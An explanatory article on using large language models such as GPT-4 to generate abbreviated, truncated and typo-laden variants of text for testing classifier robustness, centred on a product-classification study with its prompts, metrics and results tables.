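# Using a large language model to generate realistic input perturbations for testing text classifiers

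## What is being tested, and what counts as a realistic perturbation?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives examples such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether a bank's chatbot is drifting into financial advice. Developers usually score a classifier by running it on examples whose correct class they know. Those examples tend to be complete and properly spelled, while users abbreviate, leave words out and mistype. To measure how much these flaws lower the classifier's score, developers can prompt a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions, such as OpenAI's GPT-4) to add them to the clean examples, then run the classifier on the altered text.

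The clean text is the original example, whose class is known. A perturbation is a change made to an input before it reaches the classifier, and a variant is the changed input. The generator is the language model that writes the variants, and the target classifier is the model under test. Field data is the text that real users send.

Tariffs depend on the category of the goods, so a wrong category on a customs declaration can mean unpaid tax and a fine. Customs offices worldwide handled more than 1.3 billion declarations in 2022–23, according to *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (Gholamian, Romani and colleagues, 2024), a Thomson Reuters study. One of its examples, from the public electronics catalogue Icecat, is "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown", whose correct class is Mobile Phone Cases, one of 370. In a shipping document the same item might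 appear as "samsung alc820 mob. phone case". This version combines abbreviation, which shortens "mobile" without removing any words, with what the study calls amputation, which removes some words, here "Cover Brown", and keeps the rest in order. A person can still read the result easily, but a classifier trained on tidy catalogue entries may have had no examples of "mob.", and it no longer has the useful clue "cover".

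Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, put the general idea in one expression. A classifier $f$ learns from pairs of text and correct class drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Its robustness is its performance on pairs $(x', y')$ from a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, for instance its accuracy there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim \mathcal{D}'}[f(x')=y']$$

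This is the share of correct answers on the new text. The formula doesn't specify $\mathcal{D}'$, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from choosing it.

Even a tiny change to the input can lower a classifier's score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested models that sort questions by the type of answer they call for. Deleting a single letter lowered the score of BERT, a language model commonly adapted for classification, from 90.4 to 76.2. The score of ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of a word from the word's characters, fell from 84.8 to 78.5. For a developer whose users drop letters, the clean scores would therefore overstate how well both models perform and wrongly rank BERT above ELMo.

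### Two kinds of classifier

Gholamian and colleagues compared two ways of building a classifier. The first is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a fairly small pretrained model on labelled examples of the task. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a descendant of BERT, on 489,902 Icecat entries. The second is prompting, which needs no task-specific training. A large language model is given the list of classes and the product description, and returns a class name. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. In this study, those were the five training entries most similar in meaning to the product, so the prompted model can also draw on labelled data.

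Neither fine-tuning nor prompting has made the other obsolete. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned models from the BERT family competitive with prompted ones and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but the fine-tuned models beat most of them at identifying genre and topic, where the classes follow specific written guidelines. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that fine-tuned models tend to win once there is enough labelled data. Product classification has predefined classes and plenty of labelled data, which on this evidence should favour fine-tuning. Gholamian and colleagues nonetheless hypothesised that prompted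 models would do better and be more robust to degraded text.

### How to score the fall

For a given class, precision ($P$) is the share of the inputs the classifier assigns to that class that belong to it. Recall ($R$) is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low.

Suppose a test set holds 90 phone cases and 10 chargers. The classifier labels 88 of the phone cases correctly and mislabels the other two as chargers. It labels four of the chargers correctly and mislabels the other six as phone cases.

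| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone cases (90) | 88/94 = 0.94 | 88/90 = 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Chargers (10) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Macro average | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The macro average gives both classes equal weight, so the poor result on chargers lowers it. The weighted average weights each class by its number of examples, so the result on chargers has little effect on it. Weighted recall equals accuracy, which here is 92 correct out of 100.

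Weighted and macro averages can differ widely. On clean Icecat text, Gholamian and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a weighted F1 of 97.8% and a macro F1 of 88.3%. On WDC-222, a harder product dataset from mixed sources, the figures were 72.9% and 35.1%. A firm that mostly ships common goods might reasonably use the weighted score, but one with many unusual products should not.

For robustness the study uses the relative drop. With $M$ as any of these measures, $D_c$ as the clean test set and $D_p$ as the perturbed one,

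$$\Delta_r(f) = \frac{|M(D_c)-M(D_p)|}{M(D_c)}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is 20 points, or a relative drop of 25%. Because the measure uses an absolute value, an improvement on perturbed text looks the same as a loss. It also ignores the starting level, so a classifier that scores 0.20 on both clean and perturbed text has a relative drop of zero, even though it performs too poorly to deploy.

### What "adversarial" means

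Researchers apply the word "adversarial" to at least three things that call for different tests.

An adversarial example is often an input that someone searched for because it causes an error. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, defines it as an input designed to fool a model. The paper that introduced the library, *TextAttack* (2020), divides such an attack into a goal (such as flipping the prediction), constraints on what may change, a transformation (such as swapping in a synonym), and a search method that decides what to try. Chandler describes work by a group at MIT that uses a language model to check that the altered sentence still means the same. If it does and the classifier's answer changes, the sentence counts as adversarial. Most of the group's successful changes involved a single word, and in some applications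 a thousandth of the vocabulary accounted for almost half of the flipped answers. These results are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they are of very little use for estimating how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

In security, "adversarial" implies a hostile person. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes evasion attacks, in which an attacker modifies an input to a deployed model to get the answer they want. Someone who disguises abuse to get it past a moderation filter is carrying out an evasion attack. Such a person may run a search, but the published search methods are not a great guide to what would work. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about how noticeable the altered texts were, and concluded that existing attacks are impractical where humans help with checking.

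Another kind of perturbation is ordinary noise, which nobody intends as an attack but testers use as a stress test. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, classed typing errors as adversarial examples. Moradi and Samwald call nearly the same edits non-adversarial, and so does *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026). The product study by Gholamian and colleagues also belongs here because its experiment has no attacker. GPT-4 writes each variant from the product description without seeing the target classifier's output. Gholamian and colleagues use the word "attacks" throughout, but according to a footnote they use "data attack" and "data perturbation" interchangeably.

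Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complained in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that most work on adversarial text mixes up its uses in security, evaluation, explanation and the making of training data. The purpose of a test determines which accuracy figure is relevant. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) generated at least 100 variants of each film-review sentence and fed them to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that classified 95.3% of the clean sentences correctly. With random typos at the mildest level, accuracy averaged over all variants was 90.1%. On the same variants, the score fell to 35.5% when a sentence counted as correct only if the model got every one of its variants right. The average is the relevant figure for a clerk who types a description once, while the worst-case score matters if somebody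 can keep trying until an input gets past the filter.

### Two conditions for a realistic test

If the aim is to predict how a classifier will do with ordinary users, a test has to meet two conditions.

A perturbation must be "label-preserving", meaning that it leaves the correct class unchanged. Without "Brown", the Samsung description still names a phone case, but without "case" and "Cover" as well, it names a phone. A test that keeps the label Mobile Phone Cases would then count a sensible answer as an error. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving changes did not preserve the label. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge perturbed texts. For letter-level edits and a few mild word-level ones, 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For a group that included word deletion, synonym replacement and reordering, only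 39% were still meaningful and consistent with the original class. Amputation is a form of word deletion, so doing it at random risks changing the correct class.

Variants must also match field data in kind and frequency. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urges researchers to approximate the distribution a model will meet at deployment, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) warns that adversarial changes can produce examples that rarely occur in that distribution. A realistic variant need not be fluent, since a sentence full of typos may fail an automatic check for naturalness and still match what users type.

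It is easier to choose realistic kinds of perturbation than to match how often they occur. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) of Amazon studied classifiers that detect what a user wants from a dialogue system. They chose seven types of noise because these were common in such a system's traffic. For one type, abbreviation, trained staff wrote the requests by hand and specialists checked a sample for realism. On a set of flight enquiries, accuracy was 97.9% with the original wording and 85.5% with the abbreviated requests. But every request in the second set was abbreviated, so the 12-point fall doesn't show how much accuracy the service would lose overall. If one request in ten were abbreviated, overall accuracy would be about 96.7%; if nine in ten were, it would be about 86.7%. Finding out which figure is closer requires counting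 how often abbreviated requests occur in field data.

The two conditions can also conflict. Some real users presumably send descriptions so short that nobody could classify them, and a test that keeps only recoverable variants leaves those users out.

### From random typos to prompted rewriting

Early tests used simple rules. Belinkov and Bisk swapped adjacent letters, scrambled words and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They also used real mistakes, collected from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. Both kinds of error badly damaged machine translation. Training a French system on keyboard typos barely helped it with human mistakes. Its BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) rose from 4.3 to 29.8 on keyboard typos, but only from 12.6 to 13.2 on human mistakes.

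Word-level methods followed, many of them based on synonyms, and by 2020 the TextAttack library had collected 16 published attacks. The output was often poor. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that the changes made by two leading synonym attacks often failed to preserve meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. Moradi and Samwald's synonym rule produced the question "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" A rule like this doesn't take context into account, and a rule that deletes words at random is as likely to remove "case" as "brown".

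People can do much better, but they are slow. Moradi and Samwald's annotators needed about a minute to check each variant from the riskier word-level rules. Sengupta and colleagues had staff rewrite only roughly 200 requests per dataset for each type of noise, and ended up with fewer than 100 abbreviated ones because the staff left out any request they could not plausibly alter.

Prompting was meant to fill this gap. Gholamian and colleagues gave GPT-4 a product description and its category, and asked it to shorten the text as might happen in shipment details without changing the class. The model can use context to choose which words to shorten or drop, roughly as a person would, and can do this for thousands of examples with little effort. The prompt states both conditions for a realistic test in plain English, but the output may still fail to meet them.

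Recent papers still use rule-based perturbations. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) simulates real-world corruption with random letter swaps and word deletion, alongside synonyms and machine paraphrase. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) corrupts each word with probability $p(\alpha)=\alpha\,p_{\max}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, so the tester can set severity exactly, which is hard to do with a prompt. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, used prompts for some perturbations and TextAttack for typos. The typos raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, but the prompted variants had lower perplexity than the human originals. Those prompts asked for changes such as a more formal tone, so the result may not carry over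 to abbreviated or truncated text like a shipping clerk's shorthand, but it is still a concern when the goal is to imitate messy text.

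## How does a prompted model turn clean text into a degraded variant?

Gholamian and colleagues prompted GPT-4 (version 0613) to rewrite each clean product description. They gave each rewrite the same class label as the original, which assumes that rewriting did not change the correct class.

The test data were 5,000 Icecat entries, sampled so that all 370 classes appeared, and the 2,984 entries of WDC-222. Each entry has an abbreviated, an amputated and a combined variant, for a total of about 24,000 rewrites. For the combined variant, GPT-4 amputates the description and then abbreviates what is left.

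### The definitions and the prompts

The study treats a description as a sequence of tokens, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Tokens are the units a language model reads, and they are often pieces of words, but here it does no harm to think of them as whole words. Amputation keeps $k$ of them:

$$x_m=(x_{i_1},\dots,x_{i_k}),\qquad 1\le i_1<\dots<i_k\le n$$

Because the positions $i_1,\dots,i_k$ only increase, the surviving words stay in order, and nothing new can enter. Abbreviation picks a set of positions $S$ and shortens the words there:

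$$x'_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Abbr}(x_i) & \text{if } i\in S\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number of words stays at $n$. These definitions leave open which words to drop or shorten, how many, and what $\mathrm{Abbr}$ does to a word ("mobile" could become "mob.", "mbl" or "mobl"). In a rule-based test, a programmer must specify all of this in code. Here the researchers specified part of it in the prompts and left the rest to GPT-4.

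Both prompts cast GPT-4 as a new employee who classifies products for the Icecat catalogue. For abbreviation, the researchers ask it to shorten words "as could happen in shipment details". It should abbreviate no more than 20% of the words, and it must not reorder them or change the description in a way that could alter the product's class.

For amputation, they ask for a much shorter text that looks like a shipment detail, without technical characteristics or anything else that isn't strictly necessary to identify the product. A description of fewer than five words stays as it is. From a longer one, GPT-4 has to select the five most important words and put them back in their original order. (Neither rule covers a description of exactly five words, but there is only one sensible way to treat it.)

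Neither prompt includes a real shipping record or a solved example, so GPT-4 must rely on whatever it learned in training about how shipping clerks write.

The two numerical limits have consequences that are easy to miss, because both depend on the length of the description. If GPT-4 follows the instructions exactly, this happens:

| Words in clean description | Words lost in amputation | Abbreviations allowed | Abbreviations allowed in combined variant |
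|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 (29%) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 4 | 1 |

Amputation leaves at most five words, and abbreviation is capped at 20% of the words. A four-word description should therefore come through all three perturbations unchanged, while a twenty-word description loses three-quarters of its text to amputation. A single score for "amputated" text averages over both cases, so the relative drop depends partly on how long the catalogue's descriptions are. Combined variants can have fewer abbreviations than variants that are only abbreviated, because amputation comes first and the cap then allows at most one abbreviation, however long the original was.

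### The Samsung example

The study prints one description in all its forms. The middle column puts each into the notation above.

| Variant | Positions | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 to 7 | Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown |
| Abbreviated | all kept, $S=\{3,7\}$ | samsung alc820 mob. phone case cover brwn |
| Amputated | keeps 1 to 5 | samsung alc820 mobile phone case |
| Combined | keeps 1 to 5, $S=\{3\}$ | samsung alc820 mob. phone case |

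The choice of words is sensible, since "cover" repeats the meaning of "case" and colour doesn't affect the class. But the texts don't quite match the instructions.

The abbreviated variant shortens two of seven words (29%), but the cap allows only one. The combined variant shortens one of five, which is exactly at the limit. All three variants are also in lower case, although neither prompt includes an instruction to do this. Changing "Samsung" to "samsung" also violates the definition of abbreviation, which requires every word outside $S$ to stay unchanged.

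The change of case could matter more than it seems to. Sengupta and colleagues tested a case-sensitive version of BERT on flight enquiries written mostly in lower case. Putting the test questions in capitals, with no other change, cut accuracy from 97.9% to 72.2%. Lower-casing a few brand names is a much milder change, but it could still account for part of the fall that Gholamian and colleagues attribute to abbreviation and amputation. Scoring the classifier on clean descriptions that have been lower-cased but not otherwise changed would show how much.

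One example can't show how often GPT-4 broke the rules. The researchers had people check a sample of the variants for readability, but they don't report a count of rule violations.

A bigger discrepancy is that the paper describes amputation as removing tokens at random, but its prompt asks GPT-4 to keep the most important words. This hardly matters for the Samsung case, where only two of the 21 ways to remove two words from seven lose the product: dropping "case" and "Cover", or dropping "mobile" and "phone", which leaves a case for something unspecified. But if a single word names the product in a twenty-word description and five words survive at random, that word has only a one in four chance of being among them. Someone who rebuilt the test from the paper's description would get a far harsher version than the one Gholamian and colleagues ran, with many more wrong labels.

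The researchers say they amputate text because real records often lack critical attributes, but their prompt asks GPT-4 to keep whatever identifies the product. This protects the labels, but the test probably lacks records as bad as the worst ones a customs system receives.

It is also unclear how much the prompt revealed to GPT-4 about the correct label. The prompt has a placeholder, "industry_input", for the product's category "according to the hierarchy in Icecat", but the paper doesn't specify which level of the hierarchy was used. The Samsung item's categories, from broadest to narrowest, are Computers & Electronics, Telecom & Navigation, and Mobile Phone Cases. "Telecom & Navigation" would reveal little, but "Mobile Phone Cases" is the label the target classifier has to find, and a generator given that label can make sure to keep the words that point to it.

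### Other prompts

Later researchers have made different choices about how much damage to ask for and what to protect.

A prompt can leave the amount of change unlimited. To add redundancy, *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* prompts GPT-4o to paraphrase a question by inserting related but redundant knowledge, with no maximum length. In the paper's example, the eight-word question "when does the cannes film festival take place" becomes a 42-word variant that describes the festival as an internationally renowned event in a picturesque city. Few users would type that into a search box, although some do ramble.

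In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between users and an assistant, and used a separate language model, the "Distractor", to make the users' messages messier. They divided the noise into three layers. The mildest layer changes only the surface, with a casual tone, odd punctuation and a few typos. The middle layer keeps the user's aim clear but removes or blurs details such as a budget or a length limit, or refers to something the assistant can't see ("like last time"). The most severe layer makes the aim itself uncertain, for instance by having the user contradict themselves. One setting controls the overall strength of the noise, and a separate probability determines whether a message gets any noise.

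The layers are useful for testing a classifier because they separate damage that shouldn't change the correct label from damage that might. Abbreviation belongs to the surface-change layer and amputation to the missing-detail layer. A message that contradicts itself may no longer belong to its original class, so a test that reuses the original labels can't include it.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) used much heavier corruption in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*. They were building a safeguard for systems that research a question online and write a report, and they needed junk inputs to test whether the safeguard caught them. They prompt OpenAI's o4-mini for "aggressive corruption" that keeps one to three keywords and only a faint sense of the topic. The model must stay within 30% of the original length and choose three to six kinds of noise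 from a long list, which includes random capitals, scanning errors, stray web markup and broken links. The result gets a new label, Low Quality / Noise, so it doesn't need to fit the old one.

Here too, the description, prompt and output differ. The prompt asks for noise that leaves only a faint sense of the topic, but in the body of the paper Huang and colleagues describe this noise as leaving the user's intent unchanged. The output is milder than the prompt. One printed sample begins "i'm woRKiNg onnn a prOjeKTT 2 expl0re the act1ng abil1teezz" and goes on to ask for free scripts. The request is still clear, so asking for high intensity evidently produced text that looks very damaged but keeps most of its meaning.

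*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) uses the design that comes closest to imitating a hurried shipping clerk's writing. It studied models that turn an operator's request, such as where to run a piece of software, into settings for a computer network. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote each of 716 requests in three ways. One version added chatty opening and closing sentences, another reordered and reworded the request, and the third turned it into a hurried list, typically with three to five typos and shortcuts such as "pls" and "mem". In one example, a requirement for at least 2 GB of memory became "Memory: node need at least 2 GB of mem".

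The rewriting rules are much more specific than an instruction not to change the class. The model may not put typos in numbers, units, service names or the words that determine where the software runs, and any sentences it adds may not contain numbers. If the original request was faulty, the rewrite has to keep the fault, because such a request should be rejected. In the printed list, the heading "Layer" has become "Layr", but "edge", which gives the location, is unchanged.

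### Prompts compared with rules

The Samsung example shows how a rule that ignores context can make text harder to read. Sengupta and colleagues used rules to produce abbreviated text for training, including one that drops vowels, so that "people" becomes "ppl". Applied to the Samsung description, this rule turns "brown" into "brwn", as GPT-4 did, but it would also turn "mobile phone case" into "mbl phn cs". GPT-4 shortened "mobile" to "mob." and left "phone" and "case" unchanged, which is easier to read.

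Tables of real mistakes avoid some of this artificiality. For their misspelling test, Sengupta and colleagues replaced 15% of words with errors from a public collection of real misspellings. This method only works for words in the table, and they point out that it doesn't carry over well to new languages or subject areas. A product catalogue, for example, is full of brand names and model numbers that no such table would list.

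Rules can also produce plausible words in an implausible combination. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used simple rules to add noise to text that language models then judged for social bias. One rule uses a dictionary of informal spellings to replace words, and stretches vowels or final letters. At full strength it produced "abt da staminaa offf Debraaa Reeves". People write "abt", and some write "da", but it is hard to imagine anyone writing the whole phrase.

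In exchange, rules offer control, though less than a numerical setting suggests. Ryu and colleagues set a probability $p$ that each rule applies. With $p=0.3$, the share of words that changed was 16% for the rule that removes punctuation and capitals, between 25% and 29% for typos and informal spelling, and 47% when they applied all three kinds of noise in turn. The punctuation rule works on each mark and the typo rule on each word, so the same setting produces different amounts of change. The combined figure is lower than the sum of the separate ones (69%) because later rules often altered words that earlier ones had already changed.

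The order of the rules also matters. Ryu and colleagues run the dictionary rule before the typo rule because a dictionary that replaces "you" with "u" won't match "yuo". Gholamian and colleagues amputate before abbreviating, which similarly affects the result, as the table of word counts shows.

A tester can measure what a rule did, correct its setting and expect the correction to hold. With GPT-4, however, asking for 20% may produce 29% in one description and 20% in the next. A noise-strength setting like the one Ma and colleagues use has the same weakness, because the text produced at a given strength depends on a language model.

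Rules are also repeatable. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies one named edit at a time. All 63 of its rule-based edits gave identical output over 20 repeats with each of five random seeds (starting numbers that fix a program's random choices). The tool also has 16 edits that call a language model, but Tran does not guarantee that these are repeatable, because their output can vary from run to run. Gholamian and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero when the models classified products, but they report no temperature for the rewriting.

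A tester can avoid most of this by generating the variants once and saving them. Ahmed and colleagues released all 2,148 of theirs, so anyone can run another model on the same text. But nobody can be sure of producing the same kind of noise for a new dataset, especially if the generator's provider has since withdrawn or changed it.

Cost is a fairly small consideration. Tran's rule-based edits take a median of about 24 microseconds each, so 24,000 of them would take just over half a second. A language model is far slower and is billed by the token. In Ma and colleagues' work, the noise step used about 1,020 tokens per simulated conversation, which cost 1.4 cents at the February 2026 price of GPT-5.2. A seven-word product description needs only a small fraction of that output. At these prices a firm could afford to rewrite a test set of several thousand descriptions, and having people check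 the results costs more than generating them.

Rule-based edits need those checks too. Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge whether each edited text still meant the same as the original. All layout edits passed, as did all edits that substituted equivalent forms, such as abbreviations. Among word-level edits, which include typos, synonyms and dropped minor words, 74% passed. The model can make mistakes, but Moradi and Samwald's human judges also found deletions and synonyms riskier than milder edits.

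Some designs combine a language model with hand-written rules. The retrieval study used rules to add typos to a nominal 10% or 25% of words. *WebTestPilot* (2026), a study of software that tests websites from written requirements, has a language model add typos or write a brief draft with abbreviations, then cleans up the output with rules. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) uses a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, even for typos and irregular spacing.

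A language model adds least when generating typing errors, because they depend little on meaning. No simple rule will do well at choosing which five words a clerk would keep when shortening a text, because that choice depends on what the text means.

### What code can check

A program can easily check whether a variant follows several of Gholamian and colleagues' instructions. For an amputated variant, it splits both texts into words, ignores case and reads the clean text from left to right, looking for each word of the variant in turn. If it finds them all, the variant has kept the original word order and added no words. The program then counts the variant's words to check that five remain, or all of them if the original had fewer than five.

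For an abbreviated variant, the program first checks that the variant has as many words as the original, then compares the two texts word by word. Each pair should either match or consist of a word and a shorter form whose letters appear in the same order in the full word. "Mob." counts as a short form of "mobile" after the program removes the full stop, and "brwn" counts as a short form of "brown". The 20% cap applies to the number of shortened words divided by the total. A combined variant needs both tests, so the tester has to save the amputated text from the intermediate step.

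Applied to the Samsung example, the tests give these results:

| Requirement | Abbreviated | Amputated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word order | pass | pass | pass |
| At most 20% abbreviated | fail (2 of 7) | – | pass (1 of 5) |
| Five words kept | – | pass | pass |
| Other words identical, including case | fail | fail | fail |

The abbreviation test is crude. It would reject "lb" for "pound", which is a valid abbreviation, and accept "phne" for "phone", which might be a typo. But it is good enough for finding variants that need checking.

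Discarding the failed variants is simple, but it changes the makeup of the test set. Under the 20% cap, a description of four words or fewer fails if even one word is abbreviated, so the shortest descriptions would remain only if GPT-4 had left them unchanged. Retrying the generation avoids some of that loss.

It might be better for the generator to return only the positions of the five words to keep, or a list of words with their short forms, and for a program to build the variant from the original text. The program would guarantee correct word order and case, and it could enforce the cap by ignoring surplus abbreviations. The generator would still make the choices that need context.

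Checking that the right answer stays the same is harder. Ahmed and colleagues could automate much of this because the answer in their task depends on strings that a program can find. Their tests confirm that every variant keeps the original's numbers, units, service name and location, along with words such as "highest" and "lowest". Product descriptions have no such fixed list. "Case" can be removed if "Cover" stays, but a program would have to detect that the two words mean the same thing here. A simple program also can't determine whether GPT-4 chose the five most important words, or whether the result resembles text in a real shipping document.

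Even in the more favourable setting, the automatic tests didn't catch everything. After running them, Ahmed and colleagues had a person judge whether the variants of 100 requests still called for the same answer. The reviewer found that they did in 95% of cases.

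## How do classifiers perform on the degraded text?

The two best classifiers in the 2024 study scored almost the same on clean descriptions. On Icecat, DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned on clean catalogue entries, had a weighted F1 of 97.8%, and GPT-4, with five solved examples in its prompt, had 98.6%. On the combined variants, DeBERTaV3's score fell to 67.6%, while GPT-4's fell only to 96.2%.

Gholamian and colleagues ran DeBERTaV3 and three prompted models: Meta's open model Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. All are old by now. The table gives weighted F1 in per cent on Icecat and on WDC-222, which has 222 classes. A dash marks a test the researchers skipped, mainly to save money.

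| | Icecat clean | Abbreviated | Amputated | Combined | WDC-222 clean | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned | 97.8 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 36.9 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2, five examples | 95.9 | 80.6 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 97.0 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
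| GPT-4, no examples | 90.8 | – | – | 90.2 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 98.6 | – | – | 96.2 | 94.4 | 92.1 |

The classifiers did worse on rare products than these figures suggest. Macro F1, which counts every class equally, fell on Icecat from 88.3% to 41.7% for DeBERTaV3 and from 92.8% to 84.9% for GPT-4 when given examples.

### What the relative drop leaves out

For weighted F1 on Icecat's combined variants, the relative drop (the change in score divided by the clean score) is

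$$\text{DeBERTaV3: }\frac{|97.8-67.6|}{97.8}=30.9\%\qquad\text{GPT-4: }\frac{|98.6-96.2|}{98.6}=2.4\%$$

The vertical bars in the formula turn any improvement into a drop. Without examples, Llama 2 scored 36.9% on clean text and 42.0% on the combined variants, which the formula turns into a drop of 13.8%. When the researchers added a warning about abbreviations to the prompt, Llama 2 reached 54.7% on the variants. The formula then gives a drop of 48.2%, which would make Llama 2 look more fragile than DeBERTaV3. The drops that Gholamian and colleagues published avoid this problem because they were calculated only for each language model's few-shot setting, where every score fell.

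Removing the absolute value bars mostly solves this, because a negative drop then means an improvement. *PromptRobust* (2023) uses this signed version. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the signed version is lopsided when averaged over single examples. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5%, so one large gain can cancel eight large losses. The signed version is also undefined when the clean score is zero and the perturbed score isn't. Neither problem matters much for a score computed over a whole test set.

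Relative drops can also mislead if the starting score is ignored. Gholamian and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify in two steps without examples, choosing one of 17 broad product groups and then a class within it. If the first choice is wrong, the final class is wrong too. Weighted F1 was only 69.8% on clean Icecat text and 69.9% on the combined variants. By relative drop, this is GPT-4's most robust setting on Icecat, yet it scored 26 points lower on the degraded text than GPT-4 with examples.

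A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large increase in mistakes. With examples, GPT-4's accuracy on the 5,000 Icecat descriptions fell from 98.5% to 96.0%, which raised its mistakes from about 75 to 200. Without examples, its mistakes rose from about 470 to 505, and DeBERTaV3's rose from about 95 to 1,665. If each mistake can lead to a fine, these counts are more useful than the percentages.

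A developer choosing between models may care more about whether their ranking changes. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on multiple-choice questions, reports the correlation between the original ranking and the ranking under each perturbation, where 1 means the same order. For typos, the correlation was 0.82 without examples in the prompt and 0.95 with them.

### Abbreviation against amputation

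DeBERTaV3 performed better on text with missing words than on text with shortened ones. Its weighted F1 on Icecat was 85.1% for amputated text and 75.8% for abbreviated text. The gap was wider on WDC-222, with scores of 66.6% and 43.6%. This is surprising at first, because amputation can remove far more of a description than abbreviation changes.

Gholamian and colleagues don't explain the gap, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that amputation leaves whole words that were in DeBERTaV3's training data, including the most important ones if GPT-4 followed its instructions, while abbreviation can alter the word that names the product. DeBERTaV3 processes an unfamiliar string such as "mob." as one or more fragments, which may have had little connection with Mobile Phone Cases in its training data.

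Two later studies offer indirect support. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find the word that reports an event in a Bangla news sentence and name the type of event. It compared generative language models with encoders, the family that includes BERT and DeBERTaV3. With 40% of words misspelled, the larger generative models consistently did better than the encoders when the misspelling affected the event word. When it affected only the surrounding words, most differences were not statistically significant. Encoders therefore seem particularly weak at handling a misspelled event word.

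Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, made language models read maths problems one character at a time. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% normally. The 0.6-billion-parameter version fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. DeBERTaV3-base is even smaller, but it has a different design and the task was not classification.

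In the other product results, Llama 2 with examples also did worse on abbreviated text (80.6%) than on amputated text (93.1%), so the weakness isn't limited to fine-tuned models. But GPT-3.5 with examples scored about the same on both. Llama 2 did better on the combined variants (89.6%) than on those with abbreviation alone, although GPT-4 had damaged the combined ones twice, possibly because a combined variant should contain at most one abbreviation.

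Lower-casing probably doesn't explain the gap, since the printed variants of both kinds are in lower case, but it may have reduced both scores. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports that lower-casing changed the scores of 28 language models by exactly 0.0 points each. This suggests that the test sentences were already in lower case, so the result is weak evidence that lower-casing is harmless.

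### The warning in the prompt

In one setting, Gholamian and colleagues added a sentence to the classification prompt saying that parts of the description might be abbreviated or missing. The table shows how many points this added to weighted F1 on the combined variants.

| | Icecat | WDC-222 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no examples | +12.7 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2, five examples | +3.0 | +7.6 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | +0.3 | −0.9 |
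| GPT-4, no examples | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.0 | +0.1 |

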